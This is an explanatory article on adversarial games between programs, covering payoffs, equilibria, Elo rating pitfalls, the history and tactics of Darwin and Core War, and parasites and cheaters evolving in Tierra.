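# Adversarial games between AI systems as a test of cooperation and conflict, from Core War to language-model agents

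## Games, payoffs and the ways a program comes by a tactic

An adversarial game between AI systems is a contest in which two or more programs act in the same environment and at least one can gain at another's expense. People have staged such contests since the 1960s, at first mostly as a programmers' pastime and later as a research method. The programs range from a few lines of code to large language models, and the settings include blocks of computer memory, board games, simulated landscapes and working servers. A contest gives a program an opponent to improve against and lets observers see which forms of attack, defence, bargaining and cooperation arise when nobody has prescribed the outcome.

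Every such environment has a shared state, meaning everything in it that can change, such as the position of the pieces, the contents of memory or the balance of an account. Several agents, which are programs that choose actions, act on that state, and each agent's actions alter the situation the others face. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) explains that agents often observe only part of the state, and not all the same part, as when a strategy video game hides areas of the map from each player. Each agent also receives a score, called a reward or payoff, which defines what counts as doing well.

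The researcher decides which actions exist, who sees what, what earns points and when play stops, and can run the same contest thousands of times, changing one rule between runs. This control also means that a tactic may win because of a detail of the scoring. In the textbook's running example, robots collect apples on a grid, and some apples are too heavy for one robot to lift. Changing only the scoring determines whether the robots compete. If every robot scores whenever any robot collects an apple, they have no reason to compete. If only the robots that did the lifting score, they race each other to the light apples but still need each other for the heavy ones.

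### Conflict in the payoffs

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other side's loss. In chess, for example, the winner gets +1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both 0, so the scores always add up to zero. Two players in such a game have nothing to bargain over. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two drivers at a busy junction both want to avoid a collision, but each wants to get through quickly. Game theorists class mixed-motive games as general-sum games, a wider category with no restriction on how the players' scores relate.

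A strategy, or policy, is a complete rule for choosing actions. A tactic is a smaller, repeatable pattern of action that improves an agent's result against particular opponents. A best response is a strategy that scores highest given what the opponents do. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is paper. There may be more than one best response. If an opponent picks rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability, every strategy has an expected score of zero, so every strategy is a best response.

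A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random. The definition covers only changes by one player at a time, so an equilibrium can be a bad outcome for every player.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case of a bad equilibrium. Two players each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs most often used, the scores are as follows, the row player's first:

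| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 5. If the other player defects, cooperating scores 0 and defecting scores 1. Defection is the best response to either move, so a player who cares only about its own score does not need to guess what the other will do. The same reasoning applies to the other player, so both defect and score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by cooperating.

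The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives them as years in jail. If only one prisoner confesses, that prisoner serves one year and the other, who lies, serves eight. If both lie, each serves two years, and if both confess, each serves seven. Confessing counts as defection here, and the same argument applies. The argument depends on the players meeting only once, because in repeated play a defection now can lead the other player to stop cooperating later.

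Games with this structure are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Not every mixed-motive game is a social dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, as Albrecht and colleagues set it out, two hunters who pursue a stag together get 4 each, and two who hunt hares get 2 each. If only one pursues the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the one who hunts a hare gets 3. Neither hunter gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, but doubt about what the partner will do can keep them from pursuing the stag. A credible announcement might therefore be enough to secure cooperation in a Stag Hunt, while in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma a player who believes the other's promise to cooperate still scores more by defecting.

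### Four sources of tactics

The payoffs determine which tactics would succeed. How a program acquires a tactic is a separate matter, and it affects how much anyone should infer from the tactic.

The oldest source of a program's tactics is its human author. In Core War, for example, people write programs designed to destroy each other in a shared memory. The author considers likely opponents and devises a plan, including any traps, and the program carries it out.

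A second source of tactics is selection among random variants. The procedure scores each program in a population, replaces the low scorers with randomly changed copies of the high scorers, and repeats. Nobody needs to understand why a variant did well, so an effective tactic can appear without anyone designing it, and working out what it does may take some study afterwards.

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, changes a single agent through its own experience. At each step, the agent observes the situation, takes an action, and receives a new observation and a number, the reward. A complete run of steps is an episode. The agent starts by acting more or less at random, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy so that actions that led to higher total reward become more likely. The reward doesn't show which action was correct, and an action that lowers reward now may lead to a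 better position many steps later, so the algorithm has to estimate which earlier actions contributed to the result. It also has to balance trying unfamiliar actions, which may turn out worse, against repeating the best ones found so far. The algorithm usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. A low γ makes the agent favor immediate rewards. When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's opponents are changing too, so what it learned a thousand episodes ago may no longer be true.

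The newest source of tactics is a language model's reasoning during play. A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to continue a passage. Someone describes the rules and the current position to it in words, and it produces text that weighs the options and ends in a move. Its internal parameters ordinarily stay fixed throughout the game, so it adapts only through the text it has read and written so far. Unlike the other sources, it gives observers a written rationale next to each move, though the rationale may not accurately describe what produced the move. If a language model betrays an ally, the reason is harder to identify than for an agent trained from scratch on reward alone, which most likely learned to do so because betrayal scored well. The language model may be responding to the incentives, or it may be reproducing what people have written about similar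 games, possibly including the one it is playing.

A program's tactics can come from more than one source. A language model can write variants for a selection process to filter, and a designer can hand-code part of an agent and train the rest.

### Keeping score

The simplest measure of an agent is its win rate, the share of matches it wins. It means little without a list of the opponents, since even a poor agent can win 90 per cent of its matches if the opponents are weak enough.

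Elo ratings try to correct for this. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed the system for chess players. It gives each player a number, R, and turns the difference between two numbers into an expected score, which is the predicted probability of winning if there are no draws:

E(A against B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. After each match, the system adds to A's rating a constant, commonly 16 or 32, times the actual result minus the expected one. A win therefore raises a rating a lot against a much stronger player and very little against a much weaker one. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding a thousand points to every rating would change none of them. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) therefore fixes its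 scale by giving a rating of zero to a program that plays perfectly on the small boards it uses.

Rating each player with a single number assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Cyclic dominance breaks that assumption. For example, three programs might play each other equally often, with one always playing rock, one always paper and one always scissors. Each program always beats one opponent and always loses to the other, so it wins half its matches. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Equal ratings meet that condition here, because each program's predicted total against its two opponents is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and its actual total is 1 + 0 = 1. All three programs therefore get the same rating,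 and the formula predicts an even contest in every match, although each pairing always has the same winner.

The rating can also shift with who else enters, even if no program changes its play. If a second program that always plays scissors joins, and its draws with the first count as half a win each, rock has two opponents it beats and paper has two that beat it. The same condition then puts rock about 92 points above the scissors players and paper about 92 below them. On those ratings rock should beat paper roughly 74 per cent of the time, but it always loses. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that copies of an agent a player beats can inflate that player's rating.

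Elo ratings can mispredict results even when the order of strength is clear. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent, and A beats C 90 per cent. There is no cycle, but ratings that matched the first two figures would give A only about a 57 per cent chance of beating C.

How much this matters depends on the game. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes real games as mostly a mix, partly transitive and partly cyclic, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points to violations of transitivity among Go programs and in the records of human chess. Some rating systems allow for cycles, including one proposed by Balduzzi and colleagues that gives each player extra numbers to capture them. With only a few agents, it is simpler to print the full table of who beat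 whom, and a paper that reports only Elo ratings leaves out information a reader may need.

Ratings and tables cover only the opponents that entered. To test an agent against others, researchers can freeze it, so that it stops learning, and train an exploiter, an agent whose only purpose is to find and use its weaknesses. The test follows from the definition of equilibrium, since a strategy is not safe if someone can find a profitable reply to it. For example, a program that plays rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two moves 30 per cent each looks nearly random, but an exploiter that always plays paper wins 40 per cent of rounds, loses 30 and draws the rest, for an average gain of 0.1 per round. An exploiter that succeeds proves that a weakness exists. If it fails, the agent may still have a weakness, because the exploiter's training may have been too short or started in the wrong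 place.

In mixed-motive games, the group's total payoff should also be recorded. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the total is 6 when both players cooperate, 5 when only one defects and 2 when both defect. A defector that beats a cooperator 5 to 0 wins the match but lowers the total from the 6 that mutual cooperation would have produced. The total is useless in a zero-sum game, where it never changes. It also doesn't show how payoffs are distributed, since 1 and 5 add up to the same as 3 and 3, so individual scores have to be reported with it.

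### Opponents that change

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. This gives it opponents of about the right strength at every stage, without human players or hand-written rivals. When it learns to exploit a weakness in its own play, it then has reason to remove that weakness. However, the agent sees only the kinds of play that it produces itself, and it can also get stuck in a cycle. An agent that always plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then learns scissors, then returns to rock, beating its predecessor at every step without getting any better. Keeping a pool of old versions as training partners makes such cycles less likely, because the agent must keep beating strategies that it has stopped using.

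The corresponding process under selection is coevolution, in which two or more populations evolve together and the success of each depends on how the others change, as with parasites and their hosts. A variant that would once have failed may now spread because its opponents have adapted to something else.

Biologists call this continual mutual adaptation Red Queen dynamics, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes all the running one can do to stay in the same place. Leigh Van Valen's 1973 hypothesis holds that species must keep adapting just to survive against opponents that are adapting too. In a contest between programs, this can look like stagnation, because win rates against current rivals stay near half however much the programs change. Matches against opponents from many earlier generations, or against programs from outside the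 contest, can help distinguish progress from a cycle of repeated tactics.

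## Core War: programs written by people to destroy each other

Core War is a game in which two programs share a block of simulated computer memory and each tries to make the other crash. People write the programs, called warriors, beforehand and can only watch once a battle starts. People have since used selection procedures to breed warriors and language models to write them, but for most of the game's history human authors devised the tactics, and many of them published their code with notes on how it worked.

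### Darwin, the forerunner

Victor Vyssotsky proposed Core War's predecessor, Darwin, one day in August 1961. That night Douglas McIlroy wrote the umpire, a program that kept track of which program occupied which memory. The main first-hand account is Bell Labs' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971), a letter from the three players, Vyssotsky, McIlroy and Robert Morris.

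Each player's programs formed a species, with copies scattered through an arena of about 10,000 locations on an IBM 7090 mainframe. The program in control could probe a location to find out who held it, kill the occupant, or claim free space for a copy of itself. Each species could protect up to 20 of its own locations, and a program that probed a protected location lost control to the program it had probed. The last surviving species won.

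McIlroy wrote a creature only 15 cells long, which could kill but not reproduce. It was shorter than the protection limit, so it could protect all its cells, and the players had to lower the limit to stop it from being immortal. It won a few rounds before the others developed better ways of searching.

Morris's program took up 44 cells and ended the game after a couple of weeks. When it found the edge of an enemy, it attacked a cell a small distance inside. If the attack worked, it tried the same distance on its next target. If it hit a protected cell and lost control, it changed the distance the next time it ran. New copies started with a distance that had already worked, so the species adapted during play to its enemies' pattern of protection.

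Accounts differ on who wrote Darwin's unbeatable organism. A. K. Dewdney, the computer scientist who later created Core War, credited McIlroy with an unkillable organism and did not mention Morris. In their own letter, the players credited Morris with the program that ended the game, and the web history *Darwin* repeats this. The two accounts probably describe different programs, since McIlroy's was very hard to kill but rarely won.

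The letter also describes an early case of cyclic dominance. When several of Morris's species with different protection competed, one that grew at the expense of a second sometimes became vulnerable to a third, and the populations rose and fell in turn.

### A ring of memory

Dewdney got the idea from a story about a program called Creeper, which copied itself through a company's computer network until it crowded out useful work. In the story, someone then wrote Reaper to destroy every copy of Creeper and finally itself. Bob Thomas and Ray Tomlinson had created a Creeper and a Reaper in 1971 at BBN, an American research company, but Dewdney suspected that the story had grown out of the game Darwin and a later experiment at Xerox. He and a student, David Jones, built their own version of the fight, Core War, which Dewdney presented in *Scientific American* in May 1984.

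Core War programs fight inside a simulated computer called MARS, the Memory Array Redcode Simulator. Its 8,000 memory cells are arranged in a ring, so cell 0 follows cell 7999. Players write their programs, called warriors, in Redcode, a language with a handful of instructions for copying, adding, comparing and jumping. Each instruction fills one cell. Code and data share the same memory, so a warrior can rewrite its own instructions or its opponent's.

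All addresses are relative. The instruction JMP −7 sends execution back seven cells from its own position, and a warrior cannot find out its absolute position. MARS loads the two warriors at random positions, at least 1,000 cells apart in the original rules, and neither is given the other's location. It then runs one instruction from each in turn. A DAT instruction only holds data and cannot run, so a warrior whose execution reaches a DAT loses. If both are still running when time expires, the battle is a draw.

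To win, then, a warrior has to get a DAT, or something else that leads to one, into a cell that its opponent is going to execute. Dewdney's Dwarf does this with four cells:

| Cell | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAT −1 | Holds a number that serves as a pointer |
| 2 | ADD #5 −1 | Adds 5 to the number one cell back |
| 3 | MOV #0 @−2 | Writes 0 where the pointer two cells back is aimed |
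| 4 | JMP −2 | Returns to cell 2 |

The # sign marks a plain number, and the @ sign means the number stored in a cell is itself an address. A cell containing 0 counts as a DAT.

Execution starts at cell 2, where the ADD changes the pointer in cell 1 from −1 to 4. The MOV in cell 3 reads that pointer, counts four cells on from cell 1 and writes a 0 in cell 5. The JMP returns to cell 2. On the second loop the ADD raises the pointer to 9, and the next 0 lands in cell 10. Later bombs fall on cells 15, 20, 25 and so on around the ring of 8,000 cells. The bomb after cell 7995 lands on cell 0, just short of Dwarf's own code, and the next hits cell 5 again. Because 5 divides 8,000 exactly, the bombs only ever land on multiples of 5 and never hit Dwarf's code in cells 1 to 4.

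Dwarf's bombing pattern includes at least one cell of any stationary program longer than four cells. Dewdney estimated that such an opponent lasts about 1,600 execution cycles on average before it is hit. That looks low. A full sweep takes 1,600 bombs at three instructions each, so a short target at a random distance should last about half a sweep, or 2,400 of Dwarf's turns. By Dewdney's figures, when two Dwarfs fight, each wins 30 per cent of the time and 40 per cent of fights are draws. Some of those draws occur because a Dwarf is small enough to fit between another Dwarf's bombs.

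An opponent can also move away or repair the damage, and Dewdney and Jones tried both. One of their programs, Raidar, kept a strip of 100 marked cells some distance away on each side. If a strip changed, Raidar treated the change as an attack and copied itself elsewhere. Jones wrote another program that kept two copies of itself. The running copy compared itself with the idle one, corrected any differences in the idle copy, and handed over control to it. This works only if the running copy is undamaged. *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats* (1985) reports that several readers had proposed keeping three copies, so that the running one could check its instructions against two others.

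### Imp

The simplest warrior is Imp, which consists of the single instruction MOV 0 1. This instruction copies itself into the next cell. Execution then moves to that cell, where the new copy does the same. Imp moves around the ring at one cell per turn and leaves a trail of MOV 0 1 instructions behind it.

Dwarf's barrage advances five cells every three turns, which is faster than Imp moves, but that doesn't guarantee a kill. A 0 that lands ahead of Imp does no harm if Imp writes over it before executing that cell. To stop Imp, the 0 has to land on the cell that Imp is about to execute.

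If Imp reaches Dwarf first, it will most likely fill Dwarf's cells with MOV 0 1. Dwarf's JMP then sends execution back two cells to a copy of Imp's instruction, so Dwarf becomes a second Imp. The two follow each other around the ring until time runs out, and the battle is a draw.

A program can defend itself against Imp with two instructions. The first writes a 0 into the cell just before the program's code, because an Imp can only arrive from that direction. The second jumps back to repeat the write.

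### More processes, slower processes

At first each warrior had one process, or stream of execution. In 1985 Dewdney added the instruction SPL, for split, which turns one process into two. A warrior with several processes loses only when all of them have died.

Dewdney then had to decide how MARS should divide time between the two sides. Running all of one side's processes and then all of the other's would have favored whichever side created processes faster. He chose instead to alternate between the sides, with each side's processes taking turns. A warrior with ten processes still gets only one instruction per turn, so each process runs at a tenth of the speed.

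A contest between two of his example programs shows the effect. IMP GUN uses SPL to launch Imps endlessly, and IMP PIT is the two-instruction defence. Numbers alone don't overwhelm the defence, because the gun needs a thousand turns to move a thousand Imps forward one cell each, while the pit needs to fire only once to destroy an Imp that arrives.

Dewdney also considered an instruction, PCT, that would protect a cell from the next attempt to overwrite it. He meant it as a shield, but two readers, Stephen Peters and Mark Durham, independently worked out how to attack with it. Their TRAP-DWARF scatters zeros and protects each one. When an enemy copies itself over a protected zero, the zero remains in the new copy, which dies when execution reaches it. Dewdney left PCT out to keep the game simple.

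### The first tournament

The International Core War Society held the first international tournament at the Computer Museum in Boston in September 1986. Dewdney described the event in *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* (1987), and Chip Wendell, who won it, added details in *corewar history*, a post for the game's twentieth anniversary. Seventeen authors in four countries submitted 31 programs, and 27 of the programs passed the step that translates Redcode into code MARS can run.

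There wasn't time for the 465 battles of a full round robin, so the organizers split the field into two divisions. They also ran the first round in a ring of only 2,000 memory cells, where some programs designed for a larger ring destroyed themselves. The top four from each division went on to a final round in which each pair fought four times.

Wendell's MICE won. MICE and his other entry, MIDGET, both drew with Morrison Chang's CHANG1, and MICE took the deciding point by beating MIDGET. Dewdney's entry won its division but not the final round. Each pair of programs in the finals fought four battles and got the same result every time, so the order of the top three depended on very few distinct results.

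MICE has eight instructions. Two of them form a loop that copies the program, last instruction first, about 833 cells away. An SPL instruction then starts the copy running while the parent starts making another, and each copy does the same. Wendell believed MICE was the first warrior based on unlimited replication.

CHANG1 bombed memory with zeros at intervals of 16 cells, much as Dwarf does, and also ran a three-instruction factory that launched Imps. In a typical battle, MICE copied itself quickly across memory while CHANG1's bombs killed some of the copies. The Imps emerged slowly because each new one took a share of CHANG1's turns. Dewdney pointed out that a thousand Imps move a thousand times more slowly than one.

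Each copy of MICE guarded against being turned into an Imp by repeatedly checking whether its first cell, a DAT holding 0, still held 0. If the value had changed, the copy killed itself by executing a DAT. This prevented it from becoming an Imp and overwriting the other copies, and left more turns for those that survived.

In the battle that Dewdney described, MICE protected itself by replicating, and one of its copies eventually landed on CHANG1's main program and destroyed it. By then there were enough Imps in the ring, though each was nearly harmless, to keep CHANG1 alive until time ran out.

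Wendell recalled that before the tournament the only warriors he had seen by other people were Imp and Dwarf. The results letter included the source code of the eight semifinalists, so authors could now write programs to beat them. Darwin's players had made it a rule to circulate every program after each round.

### Why bombers, replicators and scanners form a cycle

In the years that followed, players sorted most warriors into three families, nicknamed stone, paper and scissors. Stones are bombers like Dwarf, which attack without first searching for the opponent. Papers are replicators like MICE. Scissors are scanners, which search memory for signs of an opponent and attack what they find. Paper tends to beat stone, stone tends to beat scissors, and scissors tend to beat paper. The guide *Strategies* explains why.

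A bomber does poorly against a replicator because each bomb stops at most one copy. The other copies then run faster, since fewer processes share the replicator's turns. Eventually one of them writes itself over the bomber.

Against a scanner, the replicator's many processes become a weakness, because copies all over the memory are easy to find. The scanner first drops SPL instructions on the copies, which players call stunning. Any process that runs into an SPL keeps creating useless new processes. These use up turns that would have gone to the copies that still work, and the replicator slows almost to a halt. The scanner can then sweep the whole memory with DATs instead of killing the copies one by one.

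Bombers beat scanners for two reasons. A scanner needs code for searching, comparing and attacking, so it is usually longer and makes a larger target. It also mistakes bombs for enemy code. Memory starts out empty, and a simple scanner looks for any cell that isn't empty. A bomber soon fills the ring with bombs, and the scanner wastes time attacking them.

These are tendencies, and programmers found ways around them. Steven Morrell's *My First Corewar Book*, from 1994, describes a series of bombers that kill the way scanners do. Stefan Strack's Armadillo drops SPL bombs, then fills the memory with DATs, which is called a core-clear. It wins every battle against a test opponent called Wait. Morrell's version of Dwarf, which bombs every fourth cell and so can miss a small target forever, wins 25 per cent and ties the rest. W. Mintardjo's Winter Werewolf clears the memory twice, first with SPLs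 and then with DATs. According to Morrell, stones were ineffective against paper until Mintardjo added this double clear to one of them.

### Decoys, quick scans and hybrids

Programmers also developed countermeasures against scanners. With bootstrapping, a warrior copies its working part to a distant location at the start and leaves the original as a decoy. Many programmers padded the abandoned code with meaningless instructions to keep a scanner busy longer. The 1995 edition of rec.games.corewar's *Core War Frequently Asked Questions* also lists ways to hide. For example, some scanners compare two cells a fixed distance apart and attack if they differ. A warrior can defeat them by placing a copy of its code at that distance, so that the two cells match.

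All this preparation takes time, and a quick scan can let a warrior attack before its opponent has finished setting up. The scan is a long series of comparisons written out one after another instead of in a loop, so no turns are spent jumping back. Each instruction checks two cells. If the scan finds something, the warrior attacks it. Otherwise, the warrior moves on to its main strategy. The extra instructions make the warrior longer, and because the scan covers only some of the memory, it's unlikely to catch a small program.

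In *Paper - Stone - Scissors Trilogy*, wangsawm judged that a hybrid, which combines two strategies, usually performs at about the average of its parts. A cross between stone and scissors might do better than a plain stone against replicators but worse against both stones and scissors. On that view, combining strategies changes which opponents a program does well against, but the program is still subject to the paper-stone-scissors cycle.

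In 1992 Anders Ivner invented the imp ring, which is very hard to kill but seldom kills other programs. Three processes each run an Imp that copies itself a third of the way around the memory instead of one cell ahead. Each process writes the instruction that the next will execute. In a memory of 8,000 cells, each copy lands 2,667 cells ahead. Three such steps come to 8,001, so the third copy lands one cell past the starting point and the whole ring moves forward.

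An Imp attached to a bomber offsets the bomber's main weakness. A replicator that overwrites the bomber still has to remove the Imps, but replicators have little offensive power, as corewar.info's *The Offense* explains, so the battle tends to end in a tie. The guide *Strategy* counts stone/imps among the most successful warriors ever written. It rates replicators with Imps lower because they tie too often and win too seldom.

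### The hills

From 1991, most competition took place on hills, permanent leagues that authors entered by email. On a typical hill described in the rec.games.corewar list, a new warrior fights 100 battles against each of the 20 warriors already there. A win earns 3 points, a tie 1 and a loss nothing. The server ranks all 21 warriors, and the lowest-ranked one drops off. A warrior's age is the number of successful challenges it has survived.

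Under this rule, a warrior that ties every battle against an opponent gets 100 points from the pairing, as much as one that wins a third of its battles and loses the rest. An author whose bomber usually loses to replicators can therefore raise its score by turning those losses into ties. Wins are still worth much more than ties, so a warrior that wins half its battles and loses the other half gets 150 points. The first round of the 1986 tournament subtracted losses from wins and ignored ties, which put a tie halfway between a loss and a win, rather than a third of the way as on the hills.

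Some programs still last for years. According to the news page *What is Core War?*, a stone/imp called Monster_Human_Grunt entered one hill in January 2006 and survived 2,289 challenges before it dropped off in 2023. A program's place on a hill, like an Elo rating, depends on which other programs have entered. On a hill crowded with replicators, for example, a scanner does well and a simple bomber does badly.

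A 2025 contest scored entries against a Nash equilibrium, which here generally means a mixture of warriors that no warrior in the pool can beat on average. A new entry that beats the mixture uses a strategy that the existing pool cannot counter, and the organizers planned to calculate a new equilibrium after the entries came in.

A battle is zero-sum if only survival counts, but the hill's scoring also changes that. A decisive battle on a hill awards 3 points in total and a tie only 2, so two warriors that would otherwise tie can score more between them if one lets the other win. *Strategy* describes warriors called handshakers that exploit this by detecting when they are fighting a copy of themselves. One copy then kills itself, and the other gets the wins. In the version notes to *Just experimenting 1.4*, the player Blake Escritt lists a handshake and a change meant to secure the maximum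 mutual score against his other programs. This is collusion, since the extra points move the pair up at the expense of everyone else on the hill.

The multi-warrior hills, where all the warriors fight at once, use a different formula. With W warriors at the start and S survivors, each survivor gets (W² − 1)/S points. If ten warriors start, a lone survivor gets 99 and two survivors get 49.5 each. Because survivors split a fixed total, letting another warrior survive lowers a warrior's score unless the other one helps to eliminate a third.

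### What a battle leaves out

Core War readily produces arms races that observers can follow step by step. Programmers answered Imps with code that destroys them on arrival, then developed imp rings. Others countered with imp-gates, which are cells that a warrior keeps bombing or altering so that no Imp can pass. To break through the gates, programmers interleaved two kinds of imp ring, one of which resists the alterations. Wendell thought warriors had improved over time and not merely rotated through old tactics, because he believed MICE would have no chance against the warriors of twenty years later. Part of the improvement came from changes to the language, since the fastest replicators of the 1990s depended on a form of addressing that Redcode did not have in 1986.

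Redundancy made MICE hard to kill, but its spare copies also slowed it down, and scanners later used the same kind of slowdown against their opponents. Redundancy also requires parts that can replace each other. Darwin's players once tried a species with two kinds of individual, one to search and kill and one to reproduce. It failed, partly because an enemy could destroy the species by wiping out just one kind.

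Communication plays almost no part in a Core War battle. Warriors can read and write memory, and two programs by the same author can recognize each other through a handshake, but the language gives them no way to make an offer that an unfamiliar opponent would understand. They also have nothing to offer, because they can't produce anything together and, without the hill's scoring, a truce gives them only a draw. Darwin's rules were looser and let members of a species communicate and cooperate in any way their author liked.

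Core War programs also do almost no learning. Morris's program got immediate feedback on each attack, because it lost control when an attack failed. MARS gives a bomber no signal of whether a bomb has hit anything, and under the basic rules nothing carries over from one battle to the next. The programmers learned instead, by reading each other's code and submitting new versions.

A later extension, described in corewar.info's *P-Space*, relaxed that last restriction by adding a private area of memory that survives between the rounds of a match. For example, a warrior can store its last result there and switch from a scanner to a replicator after a loss. Opponents soon found ways to corrupt the stored values, a tactic players call brainwashing, and Escritt's notes include a version written to resist it.

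## Tierra and bred warriors: tactics that nobody wrote

Tierra is a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The ecologist Thomas Ray built it at the University of Delaware. He wrote a single self-copying program and did not choose the tactics of the programs that evolved from it. Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) reports that parasites, resistant hosts, cooperators and cheaters all appeared among the first program's descendants. Other programmers bred Core War warriors by keeping and varying the ones that scored best.

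### How Tierra works

Tierra's programs, which Ray called creatures, share a block of memory called the soup that usually holds 60,000 instructions. Each creature has its own simulated processor and gets a small slice of running time in turn, which it spends copying itself. Tierra has no matches or scores, and a creature succeeds only by leaving descendants.

The soup soon fills up, so Ray added a "reaper", which starts killing creatures when about 80 per cent of the memory is occupied. Newborn creatures join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper kills the one at the top. A creature moves up the queue when one of its instructions produces an error, so faulty programs tend to die sooner.

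Variation comes mainly from flipped bits. Tierra flips a random bit in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions it executes, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that creatures copy. At those rates, between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of an 80-instruction program contains a copying error.

Ray argued that creatures in Tierra are free to "invent their own fitness functions" because the simulator does not grade them, but his settings still favored some creatures over others. If every creature gets the same slice of time, short programs have an advantage because they finish copying themselves sooner. Ray could remove that advantage by making the slice proportional to program length, or reverse it by giving long programs even more.

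### Templates and write protection

Ordinary machine code doesn't evolve easily, because almost any random change stops a program from working. Ray pointed out that some versions of Redcode, Core War's language, have only ten operations but about 10^11 possible instructions, because each instruction also carries addresses. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, with no numbers attached. Each is a pattern of five bits, so flipping a bit always produces another valid instruction.

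Tierra also replaces numerical addresses with templates, which are short patterns built from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, written here as 0 and 1. A jump followed by the pattern 0001 makes the system search outward in both directions for the nearest 1110, and execution continues from there. If an extra instruction appears between a jump and its target, a seven-cell jump in Redcode misses, but a template search still finds the target.

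The search extends beyond a creature's own code, however, which makes parasitism likely. Tierra protects each creature's memory from being overwritten, so creatures can't bomb each other as Core War programs do. But any creature can read or run another's code. A creature that has lost a necessary part of its code can therefore find that part in a neighbor and run it there.

### From parasites to cheaters

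The ancestor, Ray's original program, has 80 instructions. It finds the templates at its two ends, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves that much memory for a daughter. It then calls its copy procedure, which is marked by the template 1100.

A single flipped bit can turn that template into 1110, which marks the end of the creature. A creature with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much. Its daughter has no copy procedure and can't reproduce alone. But if an ancestor is nearby, the daughter finds the ancestor's copy procedure and runs it to copy itself. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

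Parasites do their hosts no direct harm, because they use their own processor time to run the hosts' code. They compete with hosts for memory and reproduce faster when equal time slices favor short programs. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches for host code fail, and the resulting errors move the parasites up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover. With mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in a cycle.

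Some hosts with 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced for a while and then died out. In some freely evolving runs, hosts of this length dominated for long periods while parasites kept appearing and failing. Occasionally a parasite with 51 instructions overcame this resistance. Ray tested one in which seven new instructions replaced one of the original parasite's 45, and it coexisted with a resistant host. He also tested 14 other parasites of the same length, but none could invade.

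The hyper-parasites not only resisted parasites but also used them to reproduce. One had 80 instructions, 19 of which differed from the ancestor's. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copy procedure, execution passes to the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop and never returns to the parasite. The loop replaces the location and size stored in the parasite's processor with those of the hyper-parasite, so from then on the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction.

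The survivors were closely related, and cooperators with 61 instructions soon took over. To measure itself again, one of these creatures jumps to a template at the end of a creature instead of the beginning. If a similar creature lies just before it in memory, the jump lands in that neighbor's tail. Execution then runs off the neighbor's end and into the beginning of the creature that made the jump. Without such a neighbor, the creature can't replicate.

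Ray attributed this cooperation to the close relationship between the creatures and to the advantage of being small. The cooperators are 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their templates have three instructions instead of four. Three instructions allow only eight templates, and catching each other's jumps helps the creatures manage with so few.

A cooperator loses almost nothing by helping, so the arrangement is not a social dilemma. The jump runs on the visitor's processor time and executes nothing important in the neighbor's tail. The arrangement works more like a shared convention, which holds as long as neighboring creatures use the same template.

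Cheaters with only 27 instructions exploited that convention. A cheater sits between two cooperators and catches the jump meant for one of them. It loads its own location and size into the visiting processor, then passes control to the cooperator's code, which copies the cheater. The cooperators can't check which creature received the jump, so being surrounded by relatives doesn't protect them from an intruder with the right template.

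The sequence from parasites to cheaters took about a billion instructions. In other experiments, Ray switched off mutation to study how the creatures affected one another. He started one community with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 kinds survived, including the parasite. He also split the ancestor by hand into two creatures, each missing a part that the other had. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable partnership. Ray did not know whether such partnerships ever evolved on their own.

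### Breeding warriors for Core War

Breeding a Core War program is more like breeding livestock, because the breeder sets the test. The usual method, a genetic algorithm, selects the programs that score best in battle and produces new ones from them by making random changes and, often, by combining parts of two parents (crossover).

John Perry, a computer scientist at UCLA, tried this around 1990 with 1,000 random programs and a set of human-written opponents. His *Core Wars Genetics* reports that the bred programs' share of battles won rose from 0.2 per cent to 21.1 per cent in ten generations. One line of warriors launched Imps and killed them when they came back around to its own code, but the line died out within a few generations. Two other bred warriors finished 12th and 16th among the 26 finalists in the 1990 international tournament.

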